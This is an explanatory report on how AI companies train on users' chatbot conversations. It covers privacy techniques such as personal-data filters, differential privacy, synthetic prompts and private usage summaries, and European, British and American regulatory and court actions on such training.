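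The only fully reliable way to remove a conversation from a model is to retrain without it, starting from a version that was not trained on it. This can be very expensive, and a company that receives deletion requests every day could not do it for each one. Developers can reduce the cost by dividing the data among several smaller models and retraining only the affected one, but the combined system may perform worse. Other "unlearning" methods adjust the existing parameters until the model stops producing the text. These are cheaper, but it is hard to prove that the information is gone rather than just harder to extract, as Nasr's result with ChatGPT illustrates.

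Companies can also block personal details when a model answers. OpenAI's *Privacy Designed With Intelligence* offers people a way to request the removal of verifiable personal data from model outputs. This may be enough if a chatbot keeps giving out someone's phone number. But it doesn't change the model's parameters, and people can only make the request if they know the model produces their data.

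Conversations can also affect models that were never trained on them. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's answers. Barbero and colleagues suggest that this indirectly trains the second model on the first model's data, since the first model reproduces parts of it. A company could therefore retire the model trained on Dana's letter and still have a successor that learned something from the letter.

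For most conversations, the influence that remains in a trained model after deletion is probably slight and reveals nothing about the user. Early deletion still helps because it can keep the text out of future training runs, leaks and court-ordered disclosures. But a user who deletes a conversation after a model has trained on it can't expect the same result as one who opted out beforehand.

### How well each route is documented

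The evidence is strongest for disclosure in court, because the orders are public and the number of conversations is known. The evidence for human review is the next strongest. Reports of it rely on leaked documents and anonymous workers, but OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged the practice, so the main uncertainty is how many conversations reviewers read and how much identifying information they see.

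The leak of the 53 images ranks third. OpenAI has admitted it, but almost everything known about its size and cause comes from the company's own unfinished review. Memorization of consumer conversations ranks last, because experiments have shown how it could happen but nobody has publicly demonstrated that it has exposed a chatbot user.

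## Ways to learn from conversations with less exposure

Developers can learn from conversations while exposing less of the original text by removing identifying details, limiting how much any one conversation affects the result, training on artificial prompts, or using only conversations that people have volunteered. Each method protects against some risks and leaves others. For example, preventing a model from reproducing a user's messages doesn't protect that user if a court orders the company to hand over the stored originals.

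### Removing identifying details

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, the model it uses to mask personal details in conversations before reviewers see them. The public version is free and small enough to run on a laptop. It labels every token as background or one of eight kinds of personal detail: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, private dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. A second step joins the labeled tokens into phrases, and software replaces each phrase with a placeholder such as PRIVATE_PERSON.

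In Dana's letter to her landlord, the filter should replace her name and street. It would leave the mould, her son's asthma and her remark about strangling the landlord, because these belong to none of its eight categories. This is partly by design. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the filter often keeps context that is not strongly linked to a person. That context makes the letter useful for training, but a neighbour could still recognize the family from it.

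Removing too much also makes the data less useful for training. In OpenAI's example, an invented work email, the filter masks the sender's name and phone number, but it also masks a product's launch date, which doesn't identify anyone. A chatbot trained on the masked email could not learn to get that date right.

On a large benchmark of artificial texts, the filter found 98% of the personal details, and 94% of what it flagged was personal. It did worse in a stress test of short English examples, some of which included a clue such as "this is my home landline number". The table shows the share of personal details it found.

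| Kind of detail | Clue before it | Clue after it | No clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 99% | 96% | 89% |
| Phone numbers | 92% | 57% | 32% |
| Addresses | 41% | 37% | 21% |
| All eight kinds | 86% | 71% | 58% |

Elsewhere, the model card gives 96% for what appear to be the same examples with the clue first, so the decline is more reliable than the exact figures. The filter also performed poorly when the clue was far from the private information. In one example, a user says that "marigold" will stand for an electricity account number but gives the number much later.

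In *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, Uppala (2026) tested the public version of the filter on 32 benchmarks. On a benchmark of artificial medical text, the filter found 82% of the personal details, but only 32% of what it flagged counted as personal. The second figure understates the filter's accuracy because the benchmark counts only details about the person asking the question, so hiding the name of that person's sister would count as a mistake.

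OpenAI uses a version with extra training, which may do better. When de Bourcy's team trained the filter on a tenth of the examples in a similar set of medical and legal texts, its combined score for finding details and avoiding false alarms rose from 54% to 96%.

Even a perfect filter for names and numbers would leave people identifiable from context. Yu, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models*, examined about 12,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The dataset's publishers had tried to remove every conversation with identifying information, but Yu's team still found at least a thousand sensitive passages. The model card for Privacy Filter includes a warning against treating the tool as a guarantee of anonymity.

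### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits what a result can reveal about any one person, whatever the text contains. Suppose a company runs the same partly random procedure twice, once on all its conversations and once on all except Dana's. If each possible result is almost as likely in one run as in the other, someone who sees the result can learn very little about what she wrote.

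Formally, a procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set of outcomes S,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ.

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee, and a smaller value makes it stricter. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases where the limit fails. Researchers usually set it well below 1 divided by the number of records.

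At ε = 1, ignoring δ, one record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7. If a model trained without Dana's conversation had a one-in-a-million chance of printing her door code, training with it could raise that chance to at most 2.7 in a million.

The next table also shows how much an attacker could learn if they start out 50% sure that Dana's conversation is in the data. The calculation again leaves out δ.

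| ε | Largest change in probability | Attacker's greatest possible certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1.04 times | 51% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 88% |
| 6 | 403 times | 99.8% |

These are worst cases, and real attackers usually learn much less. But a company that advertises differential privacy without giving ε has said little about how strong its protection is.

It also has to specify what counts as one record. If a record is a conversation and Dana has had 50 of them, the guarantee for Dana as a person is 50 times weaker. An ε of 0.04 becomes 2, and an ε of 1 becomes 50, which is practically no guarantee. Separate analyses of the same data weaken the guarantee in a similar way. Later work with a protected result can't weaken it unless that work uses the original data again.

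### Training with clipping and noise

In ordinary training, each example changes the model's parameters, and an unusual example can change them a lot. Private training limits how much each example can change them, which is called clipping, and then adds random noise to the combined change.

Suppose four conversations would change a single parameter by 0.4, −0.2, 0.6 and 8, and the last is Dana's. If the company limits each conversation's change to 1 in either direction, Dana's shrinks from 8 to 1 and the total is 1.8. Without her conversation, the total would be 0.8. If the company then adds random noise to the total, typically about 2 in either direction, an observer can't easily tell whether her conversation was included.

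The noise also hides what the other three conversations had in common. If half a million conversations pushed the same way, their total would be so large that noise of 2 would hardly matter. Private training therefore works best for patterns that many people share and worst for rare ones.

According to *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026), it also takes much more memory and time, because the developer has to calculate and limit each example's effect on the model separately.

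In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) describe a Google model with a billion parameters, at the time the largest open model trained with differential privacy from the start. They used an ε of 2 and processed about 518,000 text sequences at each step. When they gave the model the openings of about a million training passages, they detected no memorization, while every earlier Gemma model they tested had memorized some text.

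The privacy guarantee applied to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, not to each person. A long document could fill several sequences, and repeated copies counted separately. If someone's address appeared in 50 sequences, the guarantee for that address would be much weaker than an ε of 2.

VaultGemma answered 52% of a set of easy science questions correctly, compared with 71% for Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size. On trivia questions it scored 11%, compared with 40%. The team likens its performance to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. Private training may not explain the whole gap, because Gemma 3 also had a newer training recipe. According to Google Research's *VaultGemma* announcement, noise also makes training less stable and requires much larger batches.

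A company that only wants to protect conversations can avoid part of this drawback by pretraining a model normally and using clipping and noise only when it trains on users' chats. The guarantee then covers the chats but not the earlier web text. Google has since worked on tools for this kind of training. Sinha, McKenna and colleagues presented them in *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (2026), at a USENIX conference.

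### What Google promises for connected apps

Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps* mentions differential privacy, but only for chats that Gemini personalizes with data from services such as Gmail and Google Photos. Google says that before training on these chats, it takes steps to reduce personal information "or apply privacy preserving techniques like differential privacy", except when it is addressing abuse or harm.

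Google could keep this promise without ever using differential privacy, because the promise says "or". The page gives no value for ε and no unit of protection. On the same page, Google tells people not to connect apps containing confidential information that they wouldn't want used for training. On a similar page about AI Mode, the chatbot in its search engine, Google promises only to reduce personal information.

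### Replacing real prompts with artificial ones

Private training leaves a gap, because people may still read the original conversations to write or rate answers. Yu and colleagues, working with Google Research, closed it by giving those people artificial prompts. Their method has five steps:

1. Train a language model on real users' prompts with clipping and noise. The team used 180,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena.
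2. Have this model write a million new prompts.
3. Sort the new prompts into 1,000 groups by meaning.
4. Match each real prompt to the nearest group, count the matches and add noise to the counts.
5. Choose artificial prompts from each group in proportion to its noisy count.

The fourth step corrects the mix of artificial prompts. If a third of real prompts concern programming but only a fifth of the artificial ones do, the difference will appear in the counts. Each group matched 180 real prompts on average, and the noise was typically about 10, so the counts stayed fairly accurate. This step barely weakened the privacy guarantee, raising ε from 5.94 to 5.98.

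The team then had GPT-3.5 Turbo answer the selected prompts, in place of human annotators, and trained small models on the results. GPT-4 compared each of these models with one trained on prompts from academic language tasks. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the new model.

| Training prompts | ε | Preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Real, without protection | None | 68.9% |
| Artificial, with the corrected mix | 5.98 | 67.8% |
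| Artificial, with the corrected mix | 2.91 | 65.6% |
| Artificial, without the correction | 5.94 | 62.7% |
| Real, with clipping and noise | 5.94 | 60.7% |

Replacing the real prompts with artificial ones lowered performance by only 1.1 points. Private training on the real prompts lowered it by 8.2 points, perhaps because the answers, which are usually much longer than the prompts, also had to be protected. Answers to artificial prompts contain nothing private, so the developer can train on them in the ordinary way.

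The result is promising, but the models are old and small by current standards, and an ε of about 6 is a weak worst-case guarantee. It also applied to each prompt rather than to each user, so frequent users got less protection. A company still has to hold the real prompts while it trains the model that imitates them, but it could delete them afterwards to keep them out of later leaks and court orders.

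Artificial prompts don't include users' reactions to the answers, so the method loses the corrections and complaints that make real conversations informative. Yu and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, and artificial prompts worked about as well as real ones. But they used a ready-made reward model trained on public data, so they did not test whether a company can learn its own users' preferences privately.

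*Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) cites recent methods for private alignment, for private distillation in which one model scores the answers of the model being trained, and for improving synthetic text with reinforcement learning.

### Private summaries of how people use chatbots

Companies that only want to know what people use a chatbot for can publish summaries. Clio, Anthropic's system for this, relies on a language model to leave out private details. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that does not depend on the model to protect privacy.

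Urania groups similar conversations with a differentially private method, adds noise to each group's size and discards the small groups. A language model then chooses up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and a model writes each group's summary from the most common keywords alone. Because the model isn't given the conversations at this stage, it can't accidentally copy a name from one.

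Urania's privacy protection makes its results less detailed. With the loosest settings, Urania produced about 3,700 groups, and its topics overlapped 72% with those of a simplified, unprotected version of Clio. With the strictest settings, it produced about 300 groups and the overlap fell to 8%. Even the strictest settings had a total ε of at least 4. When a language model compared individual summaries, it chose the private ones 62% to 70% of the time, but it gave both kinds very low marks when it scored them separately.

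Google later used Urania with a much stricter privacy limit. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) studied 2.1 million Gemini conversations in which people created or edited images. They kept the total ε at or below 0.04 and still obtained about 800 groups, such as marketing material and building designs. No researcher looked at any image or prompt. A large dataset helps because the noise needed to hide one conversation stays the same size while the groups grow. The team also analysed a random sample, so any given conversation was unlikely to be included.

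The guarantee covers each conversation separately, and *Urania* lists protecting all of a user's conversations together as an open problem. Other systems are appearing quickly, and *SHIP* (2026) considers five methods with strict guarantees, including Urania.

### Asking people to volunteer

These techniques reduce what a conversation can expose, but they leave open whether the user agreed to its use. Some projects have asked users for permission first and offered them something in return.

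WildChat, the public collection that several of the training experiments used, came from such an exchange. Wenting Zhao and colleagues gave people free access to ChatGPT through a website, on condition that they agreed to the collection and release of their conversations. The version published in 2024 contained a million conversations. The terms were clearer than a switch on a settings page, but the exposure was greater because outsiders can download the conversations. Users also can't consent on behalf of other people, such as a colleague whose email they paste in.

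OpenAI gives eligible organizations free daily use of its models if they let it train on their API traffic, according to *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*. Customers who use the API more heavily get up to a million tokens a day on larger models and 10 million on smaller ones, and others get up to a quarter as much. Only an owner of the organization can turn sharing on, and enterprise customers can't share their traffic this way.

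Sharing API data with OpenAI in return for free tokens is opt-in for the organization, but not necessarily for the people whose words it shares. If a small company builds a tenants' advice service on the API and Dana uses it, the company can receive free tokens for sharing Dana's conversation. OpenAI requires the company to confirm that it has the necessary permissions and asks it not to include sensitive data, but leaves it to the company to tell Dana about the sharing.

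People also share conversations without payment. Vicuna, an early open chatbot, learned from chats that users had posted on the website ShareGPT. In Yu's comparison, GPT-4 chose the smaller Vicuna model 64.1% of the time, less often than it chose the model trained on real Chatbot Arena prompts without protection or the models trained on artificial prompts with the corrected mix. The test favoured those other models because its questions also came from Chatbot Arena. People who post a chat to amuse others have not clearly donated it for training.

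Volunteers are probably less representative than users who never opted out. In the vaccination trial, asking for volunteers produced a small, better-off group, while an opt-out kept nearly everyone. The reward and the host site also affect who joins. Free access attracts people who can't or won't pay, and WildChat's host, Hugging Face, is used mainly by programmers. Free API tokens are worth most to developers on small budgets and least to a hospital that can't share its data. Paying a random sample of users to take part, including people who have opted out, would reduce this bias.

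### Matching the method to the use

Artificial prompts are the best starting point for training on text. They keep real conversations away from reviewers, and they reduced quality only slightly in Yu's test. Running a filter such as Privacy Filter on the real prompts first would add some protection, since information could still leak at an ε of 6. Clipping and noise alone are harder to justify because they reduce quality more and annotators still see the original text.

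Preferences have to be learned from real people, so consent matters most here. Volunteers or paid participants can compare answers to artificial prompts without revealing anything about their own lives. For personal tastes that only emerge in real use, the company can ask permission to use specific conversations. It could also borrow the fourth step of Yu's method by counting the subjects all users discuss, adding noise to the counts, and weighting the volunteers' conversations to match. This would correct the mix of subjects, but not differences of taste between volunteers and others who ask about the same things. It would also involve processing chats from people who refused training, so the company would have to tell them.

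The right method for monitoring depends on whether the company knows what it is looking for. Differential privacy works well for counting a known failure, even a rare one. At ε = 1, the standard noise added to a single count is typically about 1.4, so a true count of 10 would usually come out between 8 and 12. But private summaries can miss a new failure, because they discard small groups and a new failure may start with only a few conversations. Someone has to be able to read those conversations, with names removed where possible. The best protections are then to store the conversations briefly, authorize few people to read them and record what those people open.

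## What European regulators and courts have done

Under the GDPR, the European privacy law, a company needs a legal ground for each way it uses personal data. Two of the law's six grounds, consent and legitimate interests, could plausibly cover training on chats. A company relying on consent has to get it before using the data, and the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled in 2019 that a pre-ticked box does not count, so consent means an opt-in. Legitimate interests lets a company use data without asking if it needs the data for a proper purpose and people's rights do not outweigh that purpose. People can then object, so in practice this ground produces an opt-out. A window with the training switch already on, like Anthropic's in 2025, would not collect valid consent in Europe, so a company using this design has to rely on legitimate interests.

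The legal right to object is narrower than most training settings, which let users opt out without giving a reason. A person who objects has to give reasons that relate to their own situation, and the company can refuse if it has compelling grounds to continue.

### The three-part test

A company can rely on legitimate interests only if its interest is legitimate, it needs the personal data to pursue that interest, and the person's interests or rights do not take precedence. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national regulators, restated these conditions in July 2026 in a consultation draft, *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*. The draft is about text collected from websites, but the same test applies to chats, including Dana's letter about the mould and her son's asthma.

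Improving a chatbot easily counts as a legitimate interest. The Court of Justice accepted in October 2024 that even a purely commercial interest can qualify, in a case about a Dutch tennis association that sold its members' details to sponsors.

Necessity is harder to show. In the tennis case, the court pointed out that the association could have asked its members first. A chatbot company can likewise ask its users on screen, whereas a company that scrapes the web has no practical way to ask millions of strangers. Developers also have substitutes for real chats. The EDPB advises companies that scrape to consider synthetic data before they collect anything. Britain's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), expects them to show why other ways of getting data are unsuitable, according to Slaughter and May's *ICO Gen AI consultation response*.

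If regulators hold chats to the same standard, Yu's experiment weakens the companies' case for training on them, because artificial prompts worked almost as well as real ones. A company could answer that artificial prompts contain no complaints or corrections, and that an opt-in would leave it with a small, unrepresentative group of volunteers. Both points are fair, but they are better arguments for training on some conversations than for training on everyone's.

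The balance depends on what people expect, how much the use could hurt them and what protection they get. In May 2024 an EDPB taskforce on ChatGPT published what William Fry's *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB* describes as preliminary views. The taskforce advised OpenAI to tell users clearly that it may train on what they type, and it treated this as a factor in the balance. Dana may have seen such a notice, but her son has never used the chatbot, so he has not seen one and has no setting to switch off. The Irish Data Protection Commission, in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), gives particular weight to children when it defines the balancing step.

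The mention of the son's asthma is also health data, and Article 9 of the GDPR bans the use of health data unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. Explicit consent is on the list, but legitimate interests is not. Another exception covers information that people have plainly made public themselves, which might include a public post about asthma but not a private chat. On a strict reading, a company therefore can't train on Dana's letter, even if it meets all three conditions, unless it gets explicit consent or removes the mention of asthma.

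The Court of Justice supported a strict reading in 2023, in a case between Meta and Germany's competition authority. It ruled that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the ban on processing sensitive data covers the whole set. A company could reply that it isn't looking for health information and filters out what it finds, but a filter for names and numbers, such as OpenAI's Privacy Filter, would leave the mention of asthma in the letter. No European regulator or court appears to have settled this point for chatbot conversations.

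### Google's legal grounds for Gemini

As of August 2026, Google said its legal grounds in Europe and the UK were its contract with users for answering their questions, and legitimate interests for training and improving its models. It asked for consent for a few features, including Memory and the use of audio and Gemini Live recordings to improve its services. Google therefore relied on legitimate interests to train on a typed question about asthma, but asked for consent to train on a recording of the same question.

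Google lists several interests, such as using chats to make answers safer and more accurate and to train new models to handle particular questions. It states that the processing is necessary for these interests, but does not explain why fewer chats, or artificial ones, would not be enough. A regulator could ask for that explanation. On balancing its interests against those of users, Google refers to "appropriate safeguards", and users can turn off the setting or file an objection through its Help Center.

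Google's list has no separate entry for health information. The company warns people not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see or Google to use. That warning may change what users can reasonably expect, but it isn't one of the exceptions in Article 9.

### Which data each case concerned

The best-known European cases involve different kinds of data, and a decision about one kind is a poor guide to how another should be treated. Someone who publishes a post, unlike someone talking to a chatbot, has chosen to show their words to other people.

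| Case | Private chats | Public posts | Scraped web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy and ChatGPT, 2023 to 2026 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ireland and X's Grok, from 2024 | No | Yes | No |
| Italy and Berlin on DeepSeek, 2025 | Yes | No | Italy asked about it |
| Ireland, Cologne and Meta AI, 2024 to 2025 | In Meta's plan, but not the main dispute | Yes | No |

### Italy and ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's chats and exposed some subscribers' payment details. Ten days later Italy's regulator, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not properly informed people, had no legal ground for training on their data and did not check users' ages.

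On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the ban if OpenAI made a series of changes. OpenAI had to give people a way to object to training, and had to use consent or legitimate interests as its legal basis for training instead of its contract with users. OpenAI introduced its switch for chat history and training on 25 April, including for users outside Italy, and ChatGPT returned to Italy three days later. OpenAI may have been planning the switch anyway, but this remains the clearest case of a European regulator affecting a training setting.

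In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI. According to Constantin, €9 million of this was for processing data without an adequate legal ground. The Garante also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. OpenAI called the decision "disproportionate", as ABC News reported in *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*.

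According to the Tribunale di Roma (2026), which heard OpenAI's appeal, the Garante accused OpenAI of failing to prove that it had identified a legal ground for training ChatGPT's models before it began to process the data. ABC News instead described the finding as one about training on users' personal data, which could suggest that it was mainly about chats. But the models behind ChatGPT at its launch had learned mostly from other text, since there were no ChatGPT conversations yet.

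The court suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI guarantee the full amount. On 18 March 2026 it annulled the whole order because the wrong regulator had issued it, without deciding whether the training was lawful. Under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop", a company with a base in the EU answers mainly to the regulator of that country. Ireland had recognized OpenAI's Irish subsidiary on 15 February 2024, before the Garante's decision of 2 November.

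The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that OpenAI had completed before February. The court disagreed, holding that a case moves to the new lead regulator unless the old one has already reached a final decision. Otherwise, regulators would have to decide what kind of violation had occurred before they knew who had the power to investigate it. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) notes that other national regulators had already sent their files to Ireland and predicts that the Italian allegations will follow.

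The Cross-Border Data Forum's commentary on the judgment, *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), sums up the record as "One Fine, Zero Survivors". This omits the €5 million fine that the Garante imposed in 2025 on the maker of Replika, a companion chatbot. But three years after the ban, Europe still had no final decision on whether OpenAI may train on its users' chats.

### Ireland, X and the EDPB's opinion

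Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is the lead regulator for many of the largest technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. It often negotiates changes before a product launches, through a voluntary process separate from its formal inquiries. The DPC does not regard this process as "carte blanche or advance approval", according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *Headlines from the DPC’s Annual Report 2024*. The process can improve a product early, but it produces few public rulings from which other companies, or users, could learn where the limits are.

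X had been training its chatbot, Grok, on Europeans' public posts through a setting that was on by default. In August 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) took the unprecedented step of asking the Irish High Court for an order against the company. Within days X agreed to stop using posts collected between 7 May and 1 August, and in September it made that commitment permanent. The commitment concerned public posts, although the setting also covered people's conversations with Grok. In April 2025 the DPC opened a formal inquiry into whether X had lawfully trained Grok on Europeans' public posts. It does not appear to have announced a decision.

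The DPC also asked the EDPB for a common European position, which the board gave in Opinion 28/2024 in December 2024. The board accepted that legitimate interests can cover the development of an AI model, and gave a chatbot that assists users as an example of a suitable purpose. National regulators still have to check necessity and balance in each case. The board suggested safeguards that could help a company pass these checks, including an opt-out that requires no reasons and a delay between collecting data and training on it, to give people time to refuse. It expressly excluded the rules on health and other sensitive data from its analysis, so the opinion doesn't resolve the problem with Dana's letter.

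The board also considered whether the GDPR still applies to a model after training. It concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous just because its parameters are numbers. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data is insignificant, and so is the likelihood that the model would reveal such data in its answers. Both assessments have to allow for any method that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

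The board set no numerical threshold. Even a chance that sounds insignificant, such as one in a million for each person, would affect about 1,000 people at a service with a billion users. Ordinary tests may not be enough evidence, since Nasr's team extracted training data from a ChatGPT model that had seemed to reproduce little of it.

Whether a model counts as anonymous affects what a regulator can do about unlawful training. If the model still contains personal data, its use may be unlawful too, and in serious cases a regulator can order the company to delete it. If the company can show that the model is anonymous and handles no personal data in use, the GDPR does not apply to that use, even if the training broke the law. The regulator could still fine the company for the training, but a person who objected too late would have no claim against the model. Companies therefore have a strong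 incentive to argue that their models are anonymous.

### DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Garante asked the Chinese company DeepSeek what personal data its chatbot collected, whether it used the data for training and whether it stored the data in China. It also asked about scraped text. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. The app had already disappeared from Italy's Apple and Google stores.

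Italy's regulator could act alone because DeepSeek, like OpenAI in March 2023, had no recognized base in the EU. In June 2025 Berlin's regulator reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal content, saying that the company was sending users' chats and uploaded files to China without adequate protection. These actions involved private conversations more directly than the Irish cases did, but neither regulator ruled on whether an opt-out is enough for training.

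### Meta AI and the Cologne ruling

Meta planned to begin training on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts in June 2024. The privacy group noyb filed complaints in 11 countries, the DPC asked Meta to wait, and Meta paused the plan. In spring 2025, Meta proposed a new version that covered adults' public posts and comments and what people typed to Meta AI. After discussions with the DPC, Meta made its notices clearer and its objection form easier to use, and gave people longer to object. The DPC let the plan proceed and asked Meta to report on how well its safeguards worked.

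A consumer organization in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia then asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop the training. The court refused on 23 May 2025, four days before Meta was due to start. It found that Meta had a legitimate interest, that no milder method would serve that interest equally well, and that users could protect themselves by objecting or by making their posts private. It also took a narrower view of the ban on using sensitive data, reasoning that if a post contained such data about someone else, the ban would take effect only when that person asked Meta to remove it.

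The ruling offers limited support for training on chats. The court reviewed the case quickly because the organization had asked for an urgent order. It also gave weight to the posts already being public and findable through a search engine. Chatbot users already thought their conversations were private, so they can't opt out by making them private.

### The duty to tell people

Whichever legal ground a company chooses, it must tell people what it will do with their data. The Court of Justice clarified this duty in September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte without first telling people that it might. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS),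 which oversees EU institutions, decided that the SRB should have told them.

The SRB argued that Deloitte couldn't identify the people behind the codes. The court accepted that coded data might not be personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. But it held that the duty to inform arises when an organization collects the data and depends on whether that organization can identify people.

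Constantin applies this to Project Lily, in which contractors read ChatGPT conversations. Even if a contractor can't tell who wrote a prompt, OpenAI had a duty to inform the user when it collected the conversation. This seems right, although the GDPR lets a company name categories of recipients instead of each recipient. A clear sentence about contractors at sign-up might be enough, but a help page that users have to search for is harder to defend.

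British guidance is similar. The ICO's *How do we ensure transparency in AI?* says that a company collecting data directly from people must inform them when it collects the data and before it trains a model on it.

### The United Kingdom

The ICO's first major chatbot case concerned private conversations, although training was not the main issue. In October 2023 the ICO provisionally found that Snap had not properly assessed the risks of My AI, Snapchat's chatbot, especially the risks to children. Snap carried out a fuller assessment, and the ICO closed the case in May 2024 without stopping the service.

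In September 2024 Meta announced that it would resume plans to train on British adults' public posts and give users a simpler way to object. The ICO did not stop Meta, but said it had not approved the plan. techUK's *Statement by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) on Generative AI training* (2024) welcomed the outcome, including the clear opt-out for users. Later that month, LinkedIn suspended training on British users' data after the ICO raised concerns.

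In 2025 the ICO began supervising 11 developers, which it chose for their market share, use of higher-risk training data and risk of breaking the rules. On 8 October 2026 it announced that ten of them had changed how they handle personal data or promised to do so. The ten are Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that the changes include clearer information, stronger ways for people to exercise their rights and tougher checks on safeguards. These changes could make opt-outs easier to find, but none, as described, would replace an opt-out with an opt-in.

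The ICO paused its work with the eleventh developer, xAI, after opening a formal investigation into Grok. *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the investigation covers how Grok uses personal data and whether it can produce harmful sexualized images.

Alongside an announcement of voluntary commitments, the ICO also acknowledged that current training practices make it hard for developers to comply with British data-protection law. It has raised the problem with the government. If the practices don't fit the law, clearer notices alone are unlikely to make them compliant.

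### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR to refer directly to AI training. The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify the EU's digital rules. A new Article 88c would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI.

Agence Europe (2026) reported in April that national governments explicitly opposed the article, and the draft described in Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) still left it out in June. But on 21 October the Council of the EU, which represents the governments, agreed on a negotiating position that included a version of it, now called Article 88bis. This version would let companies use personal data to develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interests, without asking for consent, as Cornelißen explains in *Daten-Omnibus*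 (2026).

Supporters of the Commission's clause want legal certainty. Cornelißen notes that companies often rely on legitimate interests already, but that their right to do so has been disputed. A rule in the GDPR would reduce the risk that regulators in different countries reach different conclusions. According to Agence Europe, the EDPB and the EDPS were willing to accept the clause if it came with safeguards.

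Critics believe the clause would remove most of the existing protection. In *AI* (2026), noyb argues that the law would automatically assume a company's interest outweighs people's rights whenever the company uses data for AI. The rule would also cover chats from years ago and people who have never been customers of an AI company. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, expects the largest American companies to gain most, because they hold the most data. European consumer groups also object to the clause, as BEUC explains in *EU adopts the AI Omnibus*.

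The balancing test might remain. According to Cornelißen's summary, AI training would stay under the existing provision on legitimate interests, which contains that test. But a court would probably be more reluctant to rule against a company if the law named AI training as a permitted use.

The stronger objection, according to noyb, is that the Council's new article on safeguards merely refers to rights and duties that already apply. The Commission's version included an unconditional right to object, whereas the existing right requires people to give reasons and allows a company to refuse. This difference may matter more to chatbot users than the dispute over consent, because most large providers already train on their chats by default.

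The Commission also proposed an exception for sensitive data that remains in a training set despite a company's efforts to keep it out. This exception could matter more for Dana's letter than Article 88bis does, because the health information in the letter is the main legal obstacle to training on it.

The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data so that coded data, which has no names attached, would more often fall outside the GDPR. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the Council kept the existing definition and added standards for coding. A company that separates chats from account names would therefore still have to treat the chats as personal data if it could reconnect them.

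According to noyb, Germany supported the Council's position, but Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany voted against it with Austria and Estonia, partly because it wanted the effects assessed first.

The text is not yet law. The European Parliament expects to agree on its own position in February 2027, and its political camps were still far apart in early October, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Stroebele Romero, 2026). Parliament, the Council and the Commission must then negotiate a final version. Until they do, companies that train on Europeans' chats must still pass the existing three-part test, and Ireland's regulator oversees most of the largest ones.

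## What the United States, China and other countries have done

An American company doesn't need a legal ground to use personal data. It may train on its users' conversations unless a specific law forbids it, and no general federal privacy law does. American cases therefore tend to be about whether a company kept its promises, and European cases about whether it was entitled to use the data at all.

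### The gap in federal law

Congress has passed privacy laws for particular industries. HIPAA, the health privacy law, binds hospitals, insurers and the firms that work for them. If a clinic records that Dana's son has asthma, it generally can't give his identifiable record to a chatbot company for training without authorization. But HIPAA doesn't apply when Dana types the same fact into a consumer chatbot. Broader privacy bills stalled in 2022 and 2024, partly because lawmakers disagreed about whether a federal law should override state laws and whether individuals should be able to sue.

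Some senators have proposed rules specifically for training. The AI CONSENT Act of 2024 would have required online platforms to get informed consent before using personal data to train AI. A 2025 bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have let people sue companies that did so without their express consent. Neither has become law.

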